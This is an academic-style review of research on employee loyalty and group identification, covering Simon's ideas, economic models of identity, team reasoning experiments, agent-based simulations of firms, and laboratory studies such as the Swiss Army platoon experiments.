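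However, a firm that teaches a work ethic may not keep the benefit, because competitors will bid for people who take pride in hard work wherever they are employed. Attachment to one company is worth nothing to other employers, so that company has more reason to pay for it. This would explain why firms spend money on their own songs, stories and uniforms, and leave honesty and punctuality largely to parents and schools.

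### What the models concede to Simon

These economists have conceded one point to Simon, that narrow self-interest is not enough. Akerlof and Kranton argue that an organisation that relies only on money will work badly, and they name March and Simon among those who stressed identity before them. Kreps thinks that employers can change what people want.

But loyalty enters the model as one more taste. In the model, the insider in the example is a worker who loses 0.2 more utility from high effort than from low effort, instead of 0.4. Akerlof and Kranton say in a footnote that the result for pay is therefore not new, and that only the source of the difference is new. Simon had little ground to object, since he had written in 1991 that members gain utility from their group's successes.

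Simon could have objected that the models leave out the cognitive side of identification. The insider knows every action open to her and how likely each is to succeed, and she easily finds the best one. Identity changes what she wants but not what she notices, so the model cannot describe the sales manager who overlooked the faulty gearbox. Akerlof and Kranton do describe identity as one of the ways people frame a situation, an idea they take from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, but in their formula the frame changes only the payoffs. They have therefore adopted Simon's argument about motives without the part that made it a theory of bounded rationality.

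### The charge that any taste will do

Many economists dislike explaining behaviour by tastes. In the classic statement of this view, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should treat tastes as stable and much the same for everyone, and look for differences in prices and incomes instead. Otherwise any behaviour can be explained by assuming a taste for it. If machinists stop at 140% of base pay, an economist can say that 140% is their ideal, and could have said the same of 120% if they had stopped there.

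The charge is fair when a theorist infers the taste from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It is weaker when the model also predicts other behaviour. Akerlof and Kranton's workgroup model implies that members of a close-knit group should all produce about the same amount, while close-knit groups should differ more from one another than loose ones do, because each has settled on its own norm. Stanley Seashore found both patterns in 1954 at a heavy machinery plant that assigned workers to groups almost at random. Simply adding a taste for 140% would not have yielded that prediction. But selfish workers who punish colleagues for breaking a norm would produce the same two patterns, so Seashore's result is a better reply to Stigler and Becker than to the theorists of repeated dealings.

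Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that organisations with a mission will use weaker bonuses than businesses in the same trade. Non-profit hospitals do base less of their managers' pay on performance than for-profit hospitals, but this may also be because their goals are harder to measure. Changes over time provide a better test. As managed care spread in the United States and competition increased, non-profit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic results. The model predicts this if managers had better offers elsewhere, but hospitals under financial pressure might have done it anyway. Experiments that vary the mission while holding the job and pay constant can separate these explanations.

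The models are better at specifying workers' tastes in advance than at explaining what would change them. Akerlof and Kranton's formula does not predict whether a worker will identify with the firm, her workgroup or nobody, and Simon's account of identification was hard to test for the same reason.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen thought that some conduct does not fit a model of this kind, whatever tastes the theorist adds. He illustrated his distinction between sympathy and commitment with the example of torture, in a passage that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes. A person acts from sympathy if she acts because the thought of others being tortured makes her sick, and from commitment if she feels no worse off but is ready to act because she thinks torture is wrong.

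By this standard Akerlof and Kranton's insider is not committed, because she works to avoid feeling bad about herself. Suppose an insider who finds the invoice fault could buy a harmless pill that removes guilt, and would rather pay for it than work all evening. She should take the pill and go home. A committed clerk would see no point in taking it, since her feelings were not her reason for staying.

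An economist can use the wide sense of self-interest and let utility stand for whatever the clerk chooses. That works for a single choice, but less well for people who follow rules. Suppose an employee thinks it wrong to claim the most expensive hotel on offer. If the choices are $90, $120 and $150, she takes the $120 room. If the $150 hotel is full, she takes the $90 room, although the $120 room is still available. No ranking of the three hotels produces both choices. The economist can still save the model by ranking each hotel together with the alternatives available, but such a ranking does little more than record what she did.

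Even a ranking that fits a person's choices may reveal too little about her, so Sen proposed in *Rational fools* to rank the rankings too. A clerk who went home on Friday may wish that she were someone who stayed. Her choice does not show that wish, but the wish could matter to an employer, since she might welcome a change in the job that made it easier to stay. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen credited Gary Becker and others with broadening what counts as self-interest, but complained that they still treated rationality as the pursuit of self-interest alone. He argued instead that living in a society gives people reasons to take account of other people's goals without making those goals their own.

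The distinction may matter little to the employer, since committed clerks and clerks with a strong enough identity both repair the template. It matters more if the employer hopes to create loyalty, because making people feel guilty about leaving early would influence only those whose loyalty depends on their feelings.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold departed from the usual model in a different way, by changing the question people ask and leaving the payoffs alone. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, explain the idea with a game called Hi-Lo. Two people choose High or Low without communicating. If both choose High, each gets 2, and if both choose Low, each gets 1. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Two departments face the same problem when they decide separately whether to move their customer records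 to a better system, if the records are useless unless both use the same one.

Standard game theory cannot show that High is the right choice, although it seems obviously so. A player who thinks about her own payoff should choose High if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other player will, and otherwise Low. But his choice depends in the same way on what he expects her to do, so the reasoning is circular. Both choosing High is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing alone, but so is both choosing Low.

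Making the players loyal to each other does not help. Suppose each cares only about their combined payoff. Two Highs are now worth 4 to each player, two Lows are worth 2 and a mismatch is still worth 0, so the game has the same structure and their reasoning is still circular. A person who team-reasons instead asks "What should we do?" High and High is best for the pair, so she does her part by choosing High. She does not first need to predict what the other player will do as an individual.

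Bacharach distinguished team benefactors, who want what is best for the group, from team reasoners, who also see the decision from the group's point of view. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the game from Radner's example gives the same result. In Radner's game, the pair earns $6 if both cooperate, $5 if one cheats and $2 if both cheat. A team benefactor cooperates whatever the other player does, because this always increases the total. Caring about the group's welfare is therefore enough to explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Hi-Lo, where nobody has to give up anything.

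Loyalty as a taste and identification as a point of view solve different problems for organisations. Simon's widget company needed its production and marketing departments to plan for the same number, and greater devotion to the company would not have helped either department predict which number the other would use. Team reasoning restores some of the cognitive side of identification that Akerlof and Kranton left out.

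Proponents of team reasoning disagree about when people reason as a team. Bacharach thought it depended on how a person happens to see the situation, much as people see either a goblet or two faces in the well-known drawing. In his account, a common interest makes the "we" view more likely, and the chance to profit by double-crossing the other player makes it less likely. Sugden thought that people may choose to reason as a team if everyone benefits and each has some assurance that the others will do the same.

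Theories of team reasoning also differ about what teams aim for. Bacharach sometimes used the average payoff as an example of a team's goal. Karpus and Gold show the problem with this by changing one number in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation gives each player 2, but if only the first player cheats, he gets 5 and the second gets nothing. That outcome has the highest average, 2.5, so a team maximising the average would have the second player cooperate and get nothing. Sugden's requirement of mutual advantage rules this out, because she could get at least 1 on her own.

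If the billing clerk maximises the company's total, she repairs the template. On Sugden's view, that repair alone gives her no reason to act, because her own share of the gain is tiny. But a general practice of making such repairs left everyone better off under the profit-sharing scheme, so she has reason to do her part if she is confident that others are doing theirs. Only maximising the company's total can produce loyalty in the sense of a sacrifice without repayment, while Sugden's version is closer to fair play.

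The main objection in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* is that team reasoning abandons methodological individualism, the principle that players choose what is best for themselves given their own preferences. Strong Stackelberg reasoning keeps that principle. A player chooses as though the other could foresee her choice and would then do what was best for him. In Hi-Lo she chooses High, because he would then choose High too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma he would cheat whatever she did, so she cheats as well. This explains coordination without assuming that players reason as a group, but it can't explain cooperation against a player's own interest. Defenders of team reasoning think the break with individualism is smaller than it looks. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, ordinary reasoning is the special case of a team with one member.

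### Testing team reasoning

Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo in an experiment chooses High, but this is weak evidence for team reasoning. Someone who thinks the other player will choose at random also chooses High, because a 50% chance of getting 2 is better than a 50% chance of getting 1. This kind of explanation is called cognitive hierarchy theory, which assumes that some people expect others to choose at random, that others expect to meet people of that first kind, and so on.

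Experimenters therefore use games in which the two theories predict different choices. Players choose among four cards, three worth 10 and one worth 9, and get the money only if both pick the same card. They can't tell the three 10s apart. Against a random player, a 10 has an expected value of 2.5 and the 9 only 2.25, so cognitive hierarchy theory predicts a 10. Two players who both pick a 10 match only a third of the time, for an expected 3.3 each, while two who both pick the 9 always get 9 each, so a team reasoner picks the 9.

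The results are mixed. Karpus and Gold report that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran similar experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and that the choices pointed to team reasoning in Amsterdam but against it in Nottingham. Participants had also done word tasks, which may have influenced how they played. The Amsterdam tasks involved picking the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks left more room for picking favourites. Marco Faillo and colleagues tested 11 games in which players chose slices of a pie, and team reasoning predicted the most common choice in seven. Cognitive hierarchy theory could explain the other four and three of those seven, so neither theory did better overall. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule designed new games to separate the two explanations and found that players were not simply responding to random choices.

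Karpus and Gold point out that every such experiment tests three things at once: whether people ever reason as a team, whether this game makes them do it, and whether the experimenter has guessed the team's goal correctly. A supporter of team reasoning can blame a failed prediction on either of the last two. The objection to added tastes therefore applies here too, since a theorist can adjust the team or its goal as easily as a taste.

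In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) tried to get round this problem by changing how strongly people identified with their partners, which should affect team reasoning but not cognitive hierarchies. They had 632 students play ten card games online. Half of them first read a passage full of words like "we" and "our", learned that their partner shared their nationality and political preference, and shared a lottery with them. None of this made them feel significantly closer to their partners, and it did not change their choices. They made an average of 4.8 choices consistent with team reasoning, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

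In a second experiment, Thom and colleagues created a much larger difference in closeness between partners. They asked 220 people to come to the laboratory with a friend, then paired some with the friend and others with a stranger. Friends reported feeling far closer, averaging 4.5 on a seven-point scale against 2.2 for strangers, but both groups made team choices in roughly ten of 20 games. People who felt closer to their partners did tend to make more team choices. The correlation was 0.18 in the first experiment, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. In the second it was 0.25 among strangers and close to zero among friends. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to use their knowledge of each other to guess what the other would pick.

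Among strangers, group identification was weakly correlated with team reasoning, but the experimenters could not produce team reasoning by inducing identification. Participants also rated their closeness after playing, so thinking about a joint solution may have made them feel closer. The results are disappointing for the claim that group identification makes people reason as a team, although ten minutes with a stranger, or even a friendship, differs from years in the same firm.

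These card and pie games reward players for matching, so nobody has to sacrifice anything for the group. The centipede game comes closer to testing loyalty. Two players take turns either to stop the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass, which makes the pot grow but lets the other player stop next. Selfish players who looked ahead perfectly would stop at once. In *Team reasoning*, Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018) made a joint goal more obvious in some versions, most strikingly by presenting the players as two footballers trying to score together. Players cooperated more in these versions than in the standard game, and the researchers got similar results in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup. Players who pass risk ending up with less, so the finding bears on willingness to make sacrifices as well as on coordination. But the football story may also have made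 each player more confident that the other would pass, and with enough confidence a selfish player would pass too.

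## Simulated organisations of agents with limited rationality

Akerlof and Kranton's model includes loyalty but not limited rationality. Simon's colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote computer programs in which the members of a firm know little, look at a few options at a time and learn from what happens, but these programs hardly dealt with loyalty.

### A firm without a common goal

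Richard Cyert and James March set the pattern in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* treats the book as the culmination of a line of thought that Simon began in 1947, yet the firm in the book does not need members who identify with it. Cyert and March saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things and bargain over them. The bargaining produces targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit, which can conflict.

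The firm survives because nobody has to resolve the conflicts. Each department handles its own part of a problem, and managers only have to meet targets, not do as well as possible, and attend to one target at a time. When salespeople complain that customers wait too long, managers build up stock. When the finance department later complains about the money tied up in stock, managers cut it again, without anyone weighing the two demands against each other.

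Firms also have some money to spare. Suppose the members of a coalition would all stay for payments totalling $90 million a year, and the firm takes in $100 million. Cyert and March called the remaining $10 million organisational slack. It goes on spare staff, comfortable offices or prices below what customers would pay. If income falls to $94 million, the firm can cut its slack to $4 million without giving anyone a reason to leave.

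A program in Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* used a few rules of thumb to imitate how a department-store buyer sets prices, and it matched 188 of 197 regular prices to the penny. That is impressive, but the program would match the prices equally well whether a real buyer followed such rules out of loyalty, habit or fear of the boss.

The coalition view also suggests how a firm without loyal clerks would deal with the faulty invoice template. In Cyert and March's theory, people search for a solution when results fall short of a target. Nobody would look at the template on Friday, but after some months of missing payments the finance department would miss its target and somebody would trace the cause, a delay that a loyal clerk would prevent.

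### What the programs contain

According to *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Organizations* (Puranam, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2015), researchers published about 100 papers in this tradition in the leading journals between 1963 and 2015. The simulations in these papers share a basic loop. The programmer decides which actions are possible and what each one yields. An agent, meaning a simulated person or department, starts with an incomplete or mistaken picture of these actions and their results, chooses an action, sees the result and revises the picture.

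A common rule for the last step is

new belief = old belief + φ × (result − old belief),

where φ is the speed of learning, between 0 and 1. Suppose a buyer rates a supplier at 0.66, where 1 would mean that it always delivers on time, and the next delivery is late, which counts as 0. If φ is 0.1, the rating drops to 0.594. If φ is 0.9, it drops to 0.066, and one late van has nearly ended the relationship.

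Puranam and colleagues identify four key assumptions about behaviour in these models. Agents sometimes try options that look inferior, repeat what has paid off, look for improvements close to what they already do, and search when results disappoint them. All four concern how agents search and learn, not whose results they care about. Usually the programmer gives the agent a score to raise. Some models with several agents include conflicting preferences, but motives are a side issue in this literature, which took its inspiration from Simon.

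### Two departments and four decisions

Most studies of how departments work together use a task that the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised for studying genes. Daniel Levinthal brought it to organisation research in 1997, and *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) still describes it as a standard way to represent choices that depend on one another. An organisation faces N yes-or-no decisions. Each decision contributes a score between 0 and 1 that depends on that decision and K others. The organisation's performance is the average of these scores.

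If K is zero, agents can reach the best combination by improving each decision separately. As K rises, so does the number of "local peaks", combinations that any single change would make worse even though a better combination exists. With 20 decisions there are over a million combinations, and an agent who changes one decision at a time compares the current combination with only 20 others.

Take a firm with four decisions (N = 4), each linked to one other (K = 1). The sales department sets the price list and the delivery promise, and the factory sets the maintenance schedule and the batch size. The price list and the maintenance schedule affect each other, and each scores 0.6 throughout. The delivery promise and the batch size also affect each other, as follows.

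| Delivery promise | Batches | Score of promise | Score of batches | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | Small | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Three days | Small | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Ten days | Large | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| Three days | Large | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The firm starts in the top row. In one round of search, each department considers changing one of its decisions and assumes that the other department will change nothing. Sales considers promising delivery in three days, which would raise the average of its own two scores from 0.55 to 0.7. The factory considers large batches and expects the same gain. Both make their changes, and the firm ends up in the bottom row, where each department averages 0.45. Neither will now reverse its change alone, because that would cut the score of its own decision from 0.3 to 0.1. If each department had cared about the firm's average, it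 would have expected its change to lower that average from 0.55 to 0.525 and would not have made it.

Caring about the firm does not always help, though. Suppose the two changes are alternative fixes for the same late deliveries. Either alone would raise the firm's average from 0.55 to 0.60, but together they interfere with each other and lower it to 0.45. Two managers devoted to the firm would both make their changes. In the next round, each would notice that withdrawing their own change would raise the average to 0.60, so both would withdraw and the average would return to 0.55. These managers need someone to compare their proposals, or a rule that only one department makes a change at a time.

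### Rewards for the department or the firm

In *Balancing Search and Stability* (2003), Jan Rivkin and Nicolaj Siggelkow simulate firms in which subordinates propose changes, a boss may review them, and rewards depend on departmental or firm-wide results. A firm has to search widely for good combinations of decisions and also settle on one once it is found, so arrangements that encourage search are worth more alongside arrangements that provide stability.

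According to the summary of this research in *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026), firm-wide incentives generally speed up improvement, because managers stop blocking changes that help the firm at their own department's expense. The size of the benefit depends on how much the departments' decisions affect one another.

The program runs the same whether a weight on firm-wide results represents a bonus or identification with the firm, so these findings apply to loyalty as much as to pay. But in most of these models, accepting a change takes no effort or personal time, so a manager with a tiny share in the firm's results will pursue them as faithfully as one with a large share. The billing clerk's 5 cents would be enough. The free-rider problem therefore never arises in those models, and the simulations are mostly about coordination, where the cognitive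 side of identification that Simon described matters.

Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo (2002), in *Bridging Contested Terrain*, added the possibility that people misunderstand which decisions belong together. In their main simulations, 20 decisions fall into four separate blocks of five, but the organisation may divide them differently. They compared rewards based on the results of the whole firm, a team's block of decisions or a single decision, and averaged over 200 randomly generated cases.

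A smaller example of theirs shows how narrow rewards can go wrong. Three decisions affect one another and score 0.29, 0.73 and 0.64. Changing the first two together would give 0.55, 0.64 and 0.57, raising the average from 0.55 to 0.59. If each person is rewarded only for the score of their own decision, the first person accepts the change and the second refuses. Changing only the first decision gives scores of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.18, an average of 0.31.

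Over many rounds the comparison is less one-sided. In one set of runs, firms with firm-wide rewards improved quickly but had permanently stopped improving by about round 100, because they had reached a local peak and nobody would accept a change that lowered the total. Under narrow rewards, people kept disrupting one another's arrangements, which sometimes made the firm worse but also helped it escape poor solutions. These firms eventually did about as well on average, and were still improving slightly after 1,000 rounds.

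Such disturbance may never end, though. Dosi and colleagues gave one team the power to veto changes that harmed it, which helped firms hold on to good solutions. When decisions came in linked pairs but everyone treated them as separate, narrow rewards with a veto could outperform firm-wide rewards. Simon's 1947 worry about officials attached to their own departments still holds for any single decision, but a firm may do better over time if some of its members favour their own departments.

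Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, found a related advantage in attending to fewer performance measures. When simulated organisations had many measures that were only weakly related, even simple organisations struggled to find changes that improved all of them. If a change has an even chance of improving each of five unrelated measures, for example, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of improving all five. Organisations began to improve again when agents concentrated on a few measures, or on different measures at different times, much as Cyert and March had described.

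### Norms, consciences and loyalty as numbers

Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Interactions between social norms and incentive mechanisms in organizations*, let norms develop inside the firm. Four agents make four decisions each. Two of each agent's decisions are private, like the accounting department's payroll, and two are "social", meaning every department head faces something similar, such as a choice of management style. Each agent sees the social decisions of two colleagues, remembers them for 20 rounds and gets satisfaction from matching them. A norm here is what colleagues usually do, whether or not anyone thinks it right.

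Agents also care about their pay, which depends partly on their own results and partly on their colleagues'. Suppose a department head's social decisions are whether to hold weekly meetings and whether to allow home working. Of the decisions she remembers, 75% match hers on meetings and 25% on home working, an average of 50%. Switching her decision on home working would raise the average to 75%. If she gives norms a weight of 0.3 and pay a weight of 0.7, she will switch unless doing so lowers the score that determines her pay by more than 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.7, or about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

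The three researchers varied the weight on norms (0, 0.3 or 0.5), the share of pay that depended on colleagues' results (from none to 75%) and the links between decisions. They ran each of the 48 resulting scenarios 300 times. Generally, the more the agents cared about norms, the worse the organisation performed. The loss nearly disappeared when decisions in different departments affected one another most, because matching colleagues then helped agents coordinate. It also disappeared when the departments' tasks were very similar, since what worked for one worked for the others. Team-based pay made no difference when agents' decisions didn't affect their colleagues' work, and it helped more as the links between agents increased.

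These agents copy their colleagues but don't care about the firm, so the losses come from conformity, not loyalty. Conformity and loyalty often go together in real groups, and Koumakhov read Simon as saying that identification produces both.

*Impact of different belief facets on agents' decision* (Afshar Sedigh, Purvis and colleagues, 2020) presents a model closer to loyalty. It simulates two historical trading societies, the Armenian merchants of New Julfa in Persia and the English East India Company. An agent who breaks a rule gains some revenue, but he is troubled if he acted against his own beliefs, whether or not anyone sees. His colleagues may also notice and disapprove, and the company may catch and punish him.

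Suppose a clerk in India could make £100 by breaking a company rule against trading on his own account. His conscience would trouble him as much as losing £150. Because of his personality, he gives his own beliefs a weight of 0.6 and other people's opinions 0.4, so his conscience counts for 0.6 × £150 = £90. His colleagues' disapproval would be as bad as losing £80, but they have a one-in-four chance of noticing, so it counts for 0.25 × 0.4 × £80 = £8. A company fine of £500 with a 1% chance of detection counts for £5. The total is £103, which is more than he would gain, so he obeys the rule. If he had no conscience, the total would be £13 and he would trade.

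Afshar Sedigh and colleagues found that agents' own beliefs were pivotal in whether they followed the rules, which is unsurprising because conscience is the only one of the three costs that does not depend on someone noticing. The model is more informative about how consciences change. Agents who think the organisation unfair may revise their beliefs about its rules. Ghoshal and Moran thought that distrustful managers create the cheats they fear in this way.

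Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, represent loyalty as a number in a model of teams. Loyalty makes members value the team's success and their own contribution to it, and makes effort feel less burdensome. Suppose an hour's work costs a member of a ten-person team $30 in effort and earns the team $100, shared equally. A selfish member would get only $10, so she does not work. If she values each dollar that goes to a colleague at 20 cents, her gain rises to $10 + 0.2 × $90 = $28, which is still not enough. If loyalty also makes the hour feel like $25 worth of effort, she works, though that reduction alone would not have been enough.

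Yu and Pant simulated 3,125 combinations of settings, and highly loyal members typically put in about 15 times as much effort as members with little loyalty. But the model's formulas make effort rise with loyalty, so higher effort from loyal members was almost inevitable, and the size of the effect depends on the settings. The model also reproduced contribution patterns in the Apache HTTP Server, a free program that volunteers and others have developed since 1995. An earlier study of Apache found that the top 15 contributors made more than 80% of the changes to the code. Yu and Pant interpret this as a loyal core and a fringe of free riders, but the same pattern would arise if a few programmers had much more to gain in reputation than the rest, or needed the software for their jobs.

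In Yu and Pant's model, team members choose the best effort given what the others do. In this respect it resembles Akerlof and Kranton's model more than Cyert and March's. Simulators that use language models instead of simple rules allow richer behaviour. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) includes a scenario in which language-model agents play employees whose sense of belonging affects their work. However, the scenario's description already states that relationships with colleagues and leaders significantly affect the employees' motivation, so observing this effect in a run would not be a discovery.

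In Blanco-Fernández's own model, from October 2026, agents have limited rationality and are motivated only by pay. A chief executive and 30 employees in three departments make 12 decisions. Employees earn rewards for their department's short-term results, while the chief executive's pay depends on the firm's long-term performance. The firm did best when the chief executive looked no further ahead than the employees did. It did worst, and had the widest pay gap, when the chief executive looked furthest ahead. Employees attached to the firm might also have cared about its long-term future, which would have removed their mismatch with the chief executive, but the model has no such employees.

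### How shared views narrow the search

People who identify with a group also tend to see things as it does, and in some simulations this makes the group less competent. The best-known example is James March's 1991 model, one of the few that Puranam and colleagues consider canonical. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about 30 facts, some right and some wrong, and the organisation has an official view of each fact. Members gradually adopt the official view, which in turn gradually shifts towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. The organisation ended up with fewer correct beliefs when members learned quickly than when they learned slowly, because fast learners gave up their correct but unusual beliefs before these could influence the official view.

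Docility can hurt an employer, because a firm that is very good at getting recruits to adopt its official view loses what they knew when they arrived. March found that some turnover helped because newcomers brought different beliefs, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced. Both effects depend on the official view having no other source of correction, so a firm that gets quick, clear feedback from its customers has less need of dissenting recruits.

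Dosi and colleagues compared selfish agents, whom the firm must pay to control, with cooperative agents they called "angels". Angels who understood which decisions belonged together did better than the selfish agents, but angels who grouped the decisions wrongly could do worse than selfish agents who considered only two decisions at a time. Because the two organisations in this last comparison also divided the problem differently, it does not show that selfishness was an advantage. It does show that the harm from misunderstanding the problem can outweigh the benefit of loyalty.

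### What a program can settle

A simulation can show that a pattern does not require loyalty. If selfish agents with limited knowledge produce stable prices, lasting truces between departments or steadily improving results, these patterns do not prove that real employees are loyal. Cyert and March's work and much of the research on departmental rewards count against Simon's strong claim in this way. Organisations can hold together and improve without shared attachment, at least where members lose nothing by taking part.

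It is harder to show by simulation that loyalty is required, because the programmer can rule out only the alternatives she has tried. In Afshar Sedigh and colleagues' model, only a conscience can stop an unwatched clerk who is tempted to trade. If the model also included habits, a clerk who had learned to obey a strict supervisor at home might keep obeying for years in India without a conscience.

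Simulations also cannot show how loyal real people are. Khodzhimatov and colleagues' model assumes a weight of 0.3 on norms, and its results would be the same if real employees' weight were 0.05. Puranam and colleagues report that researchers have rarely tested the predictions of such models directly, and that many treat the models more as metaphors. They suggest having people do the agents' tasks in the laboratory.

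## Laboratory experiments on group membership

In a laboratory, an experimenter can offer people money to act selfishly and count how many refuse. She can also remove the usual reasons for cooperating. If two anonymous people play a one-shot game, in which they deal with each other only once, neither can build a reputation, please a boss or take revenge later. Efficiency wages, career concerns and relational contracts therefore cannot explain any cooperation that remains.

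Loyalty is only one possible explanation. People may be fair to everyone, enjoy giving, or follow habits they learned in repeated dealings. Experimenters therefore compare how people treat members of their own group with how they treat outsiders. A difference is evidence of attachment to the group.

### Groups with almost no content

The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour a group. In 1971 they divided schoolboys into groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Each boy then divided rewards between other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. The boys gave more to members of their own group. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, list four conditions that make a group "minimal": people are assigned to it at random, members do not interact, nobody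 knows who the other members are, and people's choices do not affect their own earnings.

The fourth condition is a problem for anyone interested in loyalty, because loyalty requires a sacrifice and the boys gave up nothing to favour their group. When economists made people give up money to favour their group, the favouritism often shrank or disappeared. Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini found in 2007 that people in a Prisoner's Dilemma were no more likely to cooperate with someone who merely shared their group label. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman concluded from a game about shared contributions that "just being identified with a team is, alone, insufficient to overcome self-interest". In both studies, stronger groups, such as ones that had solved problems together, did cooperate more.

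### Swiss officers in week three

In real groups, friends and colleagues often choose one another, so people who help their own group may have joined it because they already liked its members. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006), in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, avoided this problem by studying officers in the Swiss Army. New officers from all branches attend a joint four-week course, and the army assigns them to platoons at random. They spend nearly the whole day with their platoon. Most already know people in other platoons, but they meet members of their own off duty 2.2 times a week on average, compared with 0.6 times for members of other platoons. After four weeks the army dissolves the platoons and sends the officers to different places.

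In the third week, 116 officers played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Each started with 20 points, worth 5 Swiss francs or about $4, and could keep them or pass them all to a partner. The experimenters doubled any points passed. If both officers passed their points, each got 40, and if both kept them, each got 20. If only one passed, he got nothing and his partner got 60. Whatever the partner did, an officer earned 20 points more by keeping his points.

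Each officer knew only whether his partner came from his own platoon or another one. The experimenters posted the earnings to the officers' homes ten days later, after the platoons had disbanded, so nobody could find out during the course how his partner had treated him. In relational contract terms, this was the last period, when selfish people have no reason to honour an informal agreement.

Yet 69% passed their points to a member of their own platoon, and 50% passed them to an officer from another platoon. Narrow self-interest predicts that nobody would do either. Much of the cooperation therefore did not depend on sharing a platoon, though some of it may reflect loyalty to the army, since the outsiders were officers in it too. The gap of 19 percentage points is the evidence for loyalty to the platoon. With only 116 people choosing, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2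 to about 37 percentage points.

Another 112 officers acted as judges. Each judge had 70 points, saw every possible combination of choices by two players and could pay to punish one of them. Each deduction point cost the judge 1 point and the player 3. Judges assigned about 3.3 deduction points to a player who kept his points when his partner was not from the judge's platoon, and about 4.7 when the partner was. Whether the punished player was from the judge's platoon made no difference. Judges thus paid slightly more, about a third of a franc, to defend members of their own platoon, and they showed no general hostility to outsiders.

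### Do people simply expect their own group to cooperate?

The officers guessed that 57% of their own platoon would pass the points, but only 41% of another platoon. Once Goette and colleagues took these guesses into account, platoon membership had little further effect on what an officer did. Officers may have cooperated with their own platoon because they expected its members to cooperate, and they may have been just as willing to cooperate with anyone else they expected to do the same.

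Even if this explanation is right, narrow self-interest does not account for the officers' choices. A selfish officer who feels sure that his partner will pass should keep his own points and collect 60 instead of 40. An officer who passes because he expects his partner to pass either prefers to return cooperation, which is an unselfish motive, or follows a rule of thumb that works in ordinary life, where people who help members of their group can usually count on help from another member later. The psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari proposed that this expectation of reciprocity accounts for favouritism in minimal groups. The officers' guesses about their partners cannot settle whether it explains their choices, because a man who wants to help his platoon may assume that his comrades feel the same.

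Yamagishi and Kiyonari tested their idea by changing the order of play. When two players chose at the same time, they cooperated more with members of their own group. When one player chose first and believed that his partner would see the choice before responding, this preference disappeared. A first mover can encourage his partner to return a favour by cooperating first, so he has less need to rely on shared group membership.

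Expectations about what others will do cannot explain the favouritism in two experiments. Chen and Li report that in Brent Simpson's (2006) experiment, people who were told that their partner had already cooperated were still more likely to cooperate in return if the partner was from their own group. The Swiss judges knew exactly what each player had done in the case they were judging, and still defended their own platoon more strongly.

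Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined this kind of evidence in a 2014 meta-analysis. Favouritism towards one's own group averaged 0.42 standard deviations in games where each player's earnings depended on the other's choice, and 0.19 in games where one person decided how much to give and could expect nothing back. Favouritism was also stronger when both partners knew that they shared a group than when only one did. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to explain a good part of favouritism, but a small effect remains without it.

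The difference would matter to an employer, because people who help in the expectation that colleagues will help too will stop when they lose that confidence, for instance after a round of dismissals, even if they like the company as much as before. The billing clerk's repair does not depend on a partner's choice, so confidence in colleagues can motivate her only if she sees it as her share of a general practice, as in Sugden's version of team reasoning.

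### When platoons compete

With Matthias Sutter, the same researchers later ran the experiment on 297 more officers and added competition. *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010) combines these officers with the original 228, for a total of 525. In the new version, every member of the platoon with the highest average earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma received a bonus of 20 points. Cooperation raised the pair's earnings and so helped a platoon to win. A selfish officer still did better by keeping his points, because passing them meant losing 20 for certain in return for, at most, a chance of winning 20.

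The officers cooperated with outsiders about as often as before, but cooperation within platoons rose to about 86%, and the gap between the two doubled from 18 points to 36. (The original rates, 69% and 50%, gave a gap of 19 points, but the later paper reports it as 18.)

The bonus made each officer's cooperation more valuable to his platoon. If a platoon has 21 members in the experiment and one man's choice has a 5% chance of deciding who wins, passing his points raises his own expected bonus by 1 point and his 20 comrades' by 20 points in total. An officer who cares about his platoon therefore has more reason to cooperate, while a selfish one still loses by cooperating and someone who just enjoys giving has no new reason to. This nearly separates loyalty from warm glow, but the officers also expected more favouritism from others. The gap between the cooperation they predicted inside and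 outside platoons widened from 18 points to 31, so officers who like to match what others do would also have cooperated more.

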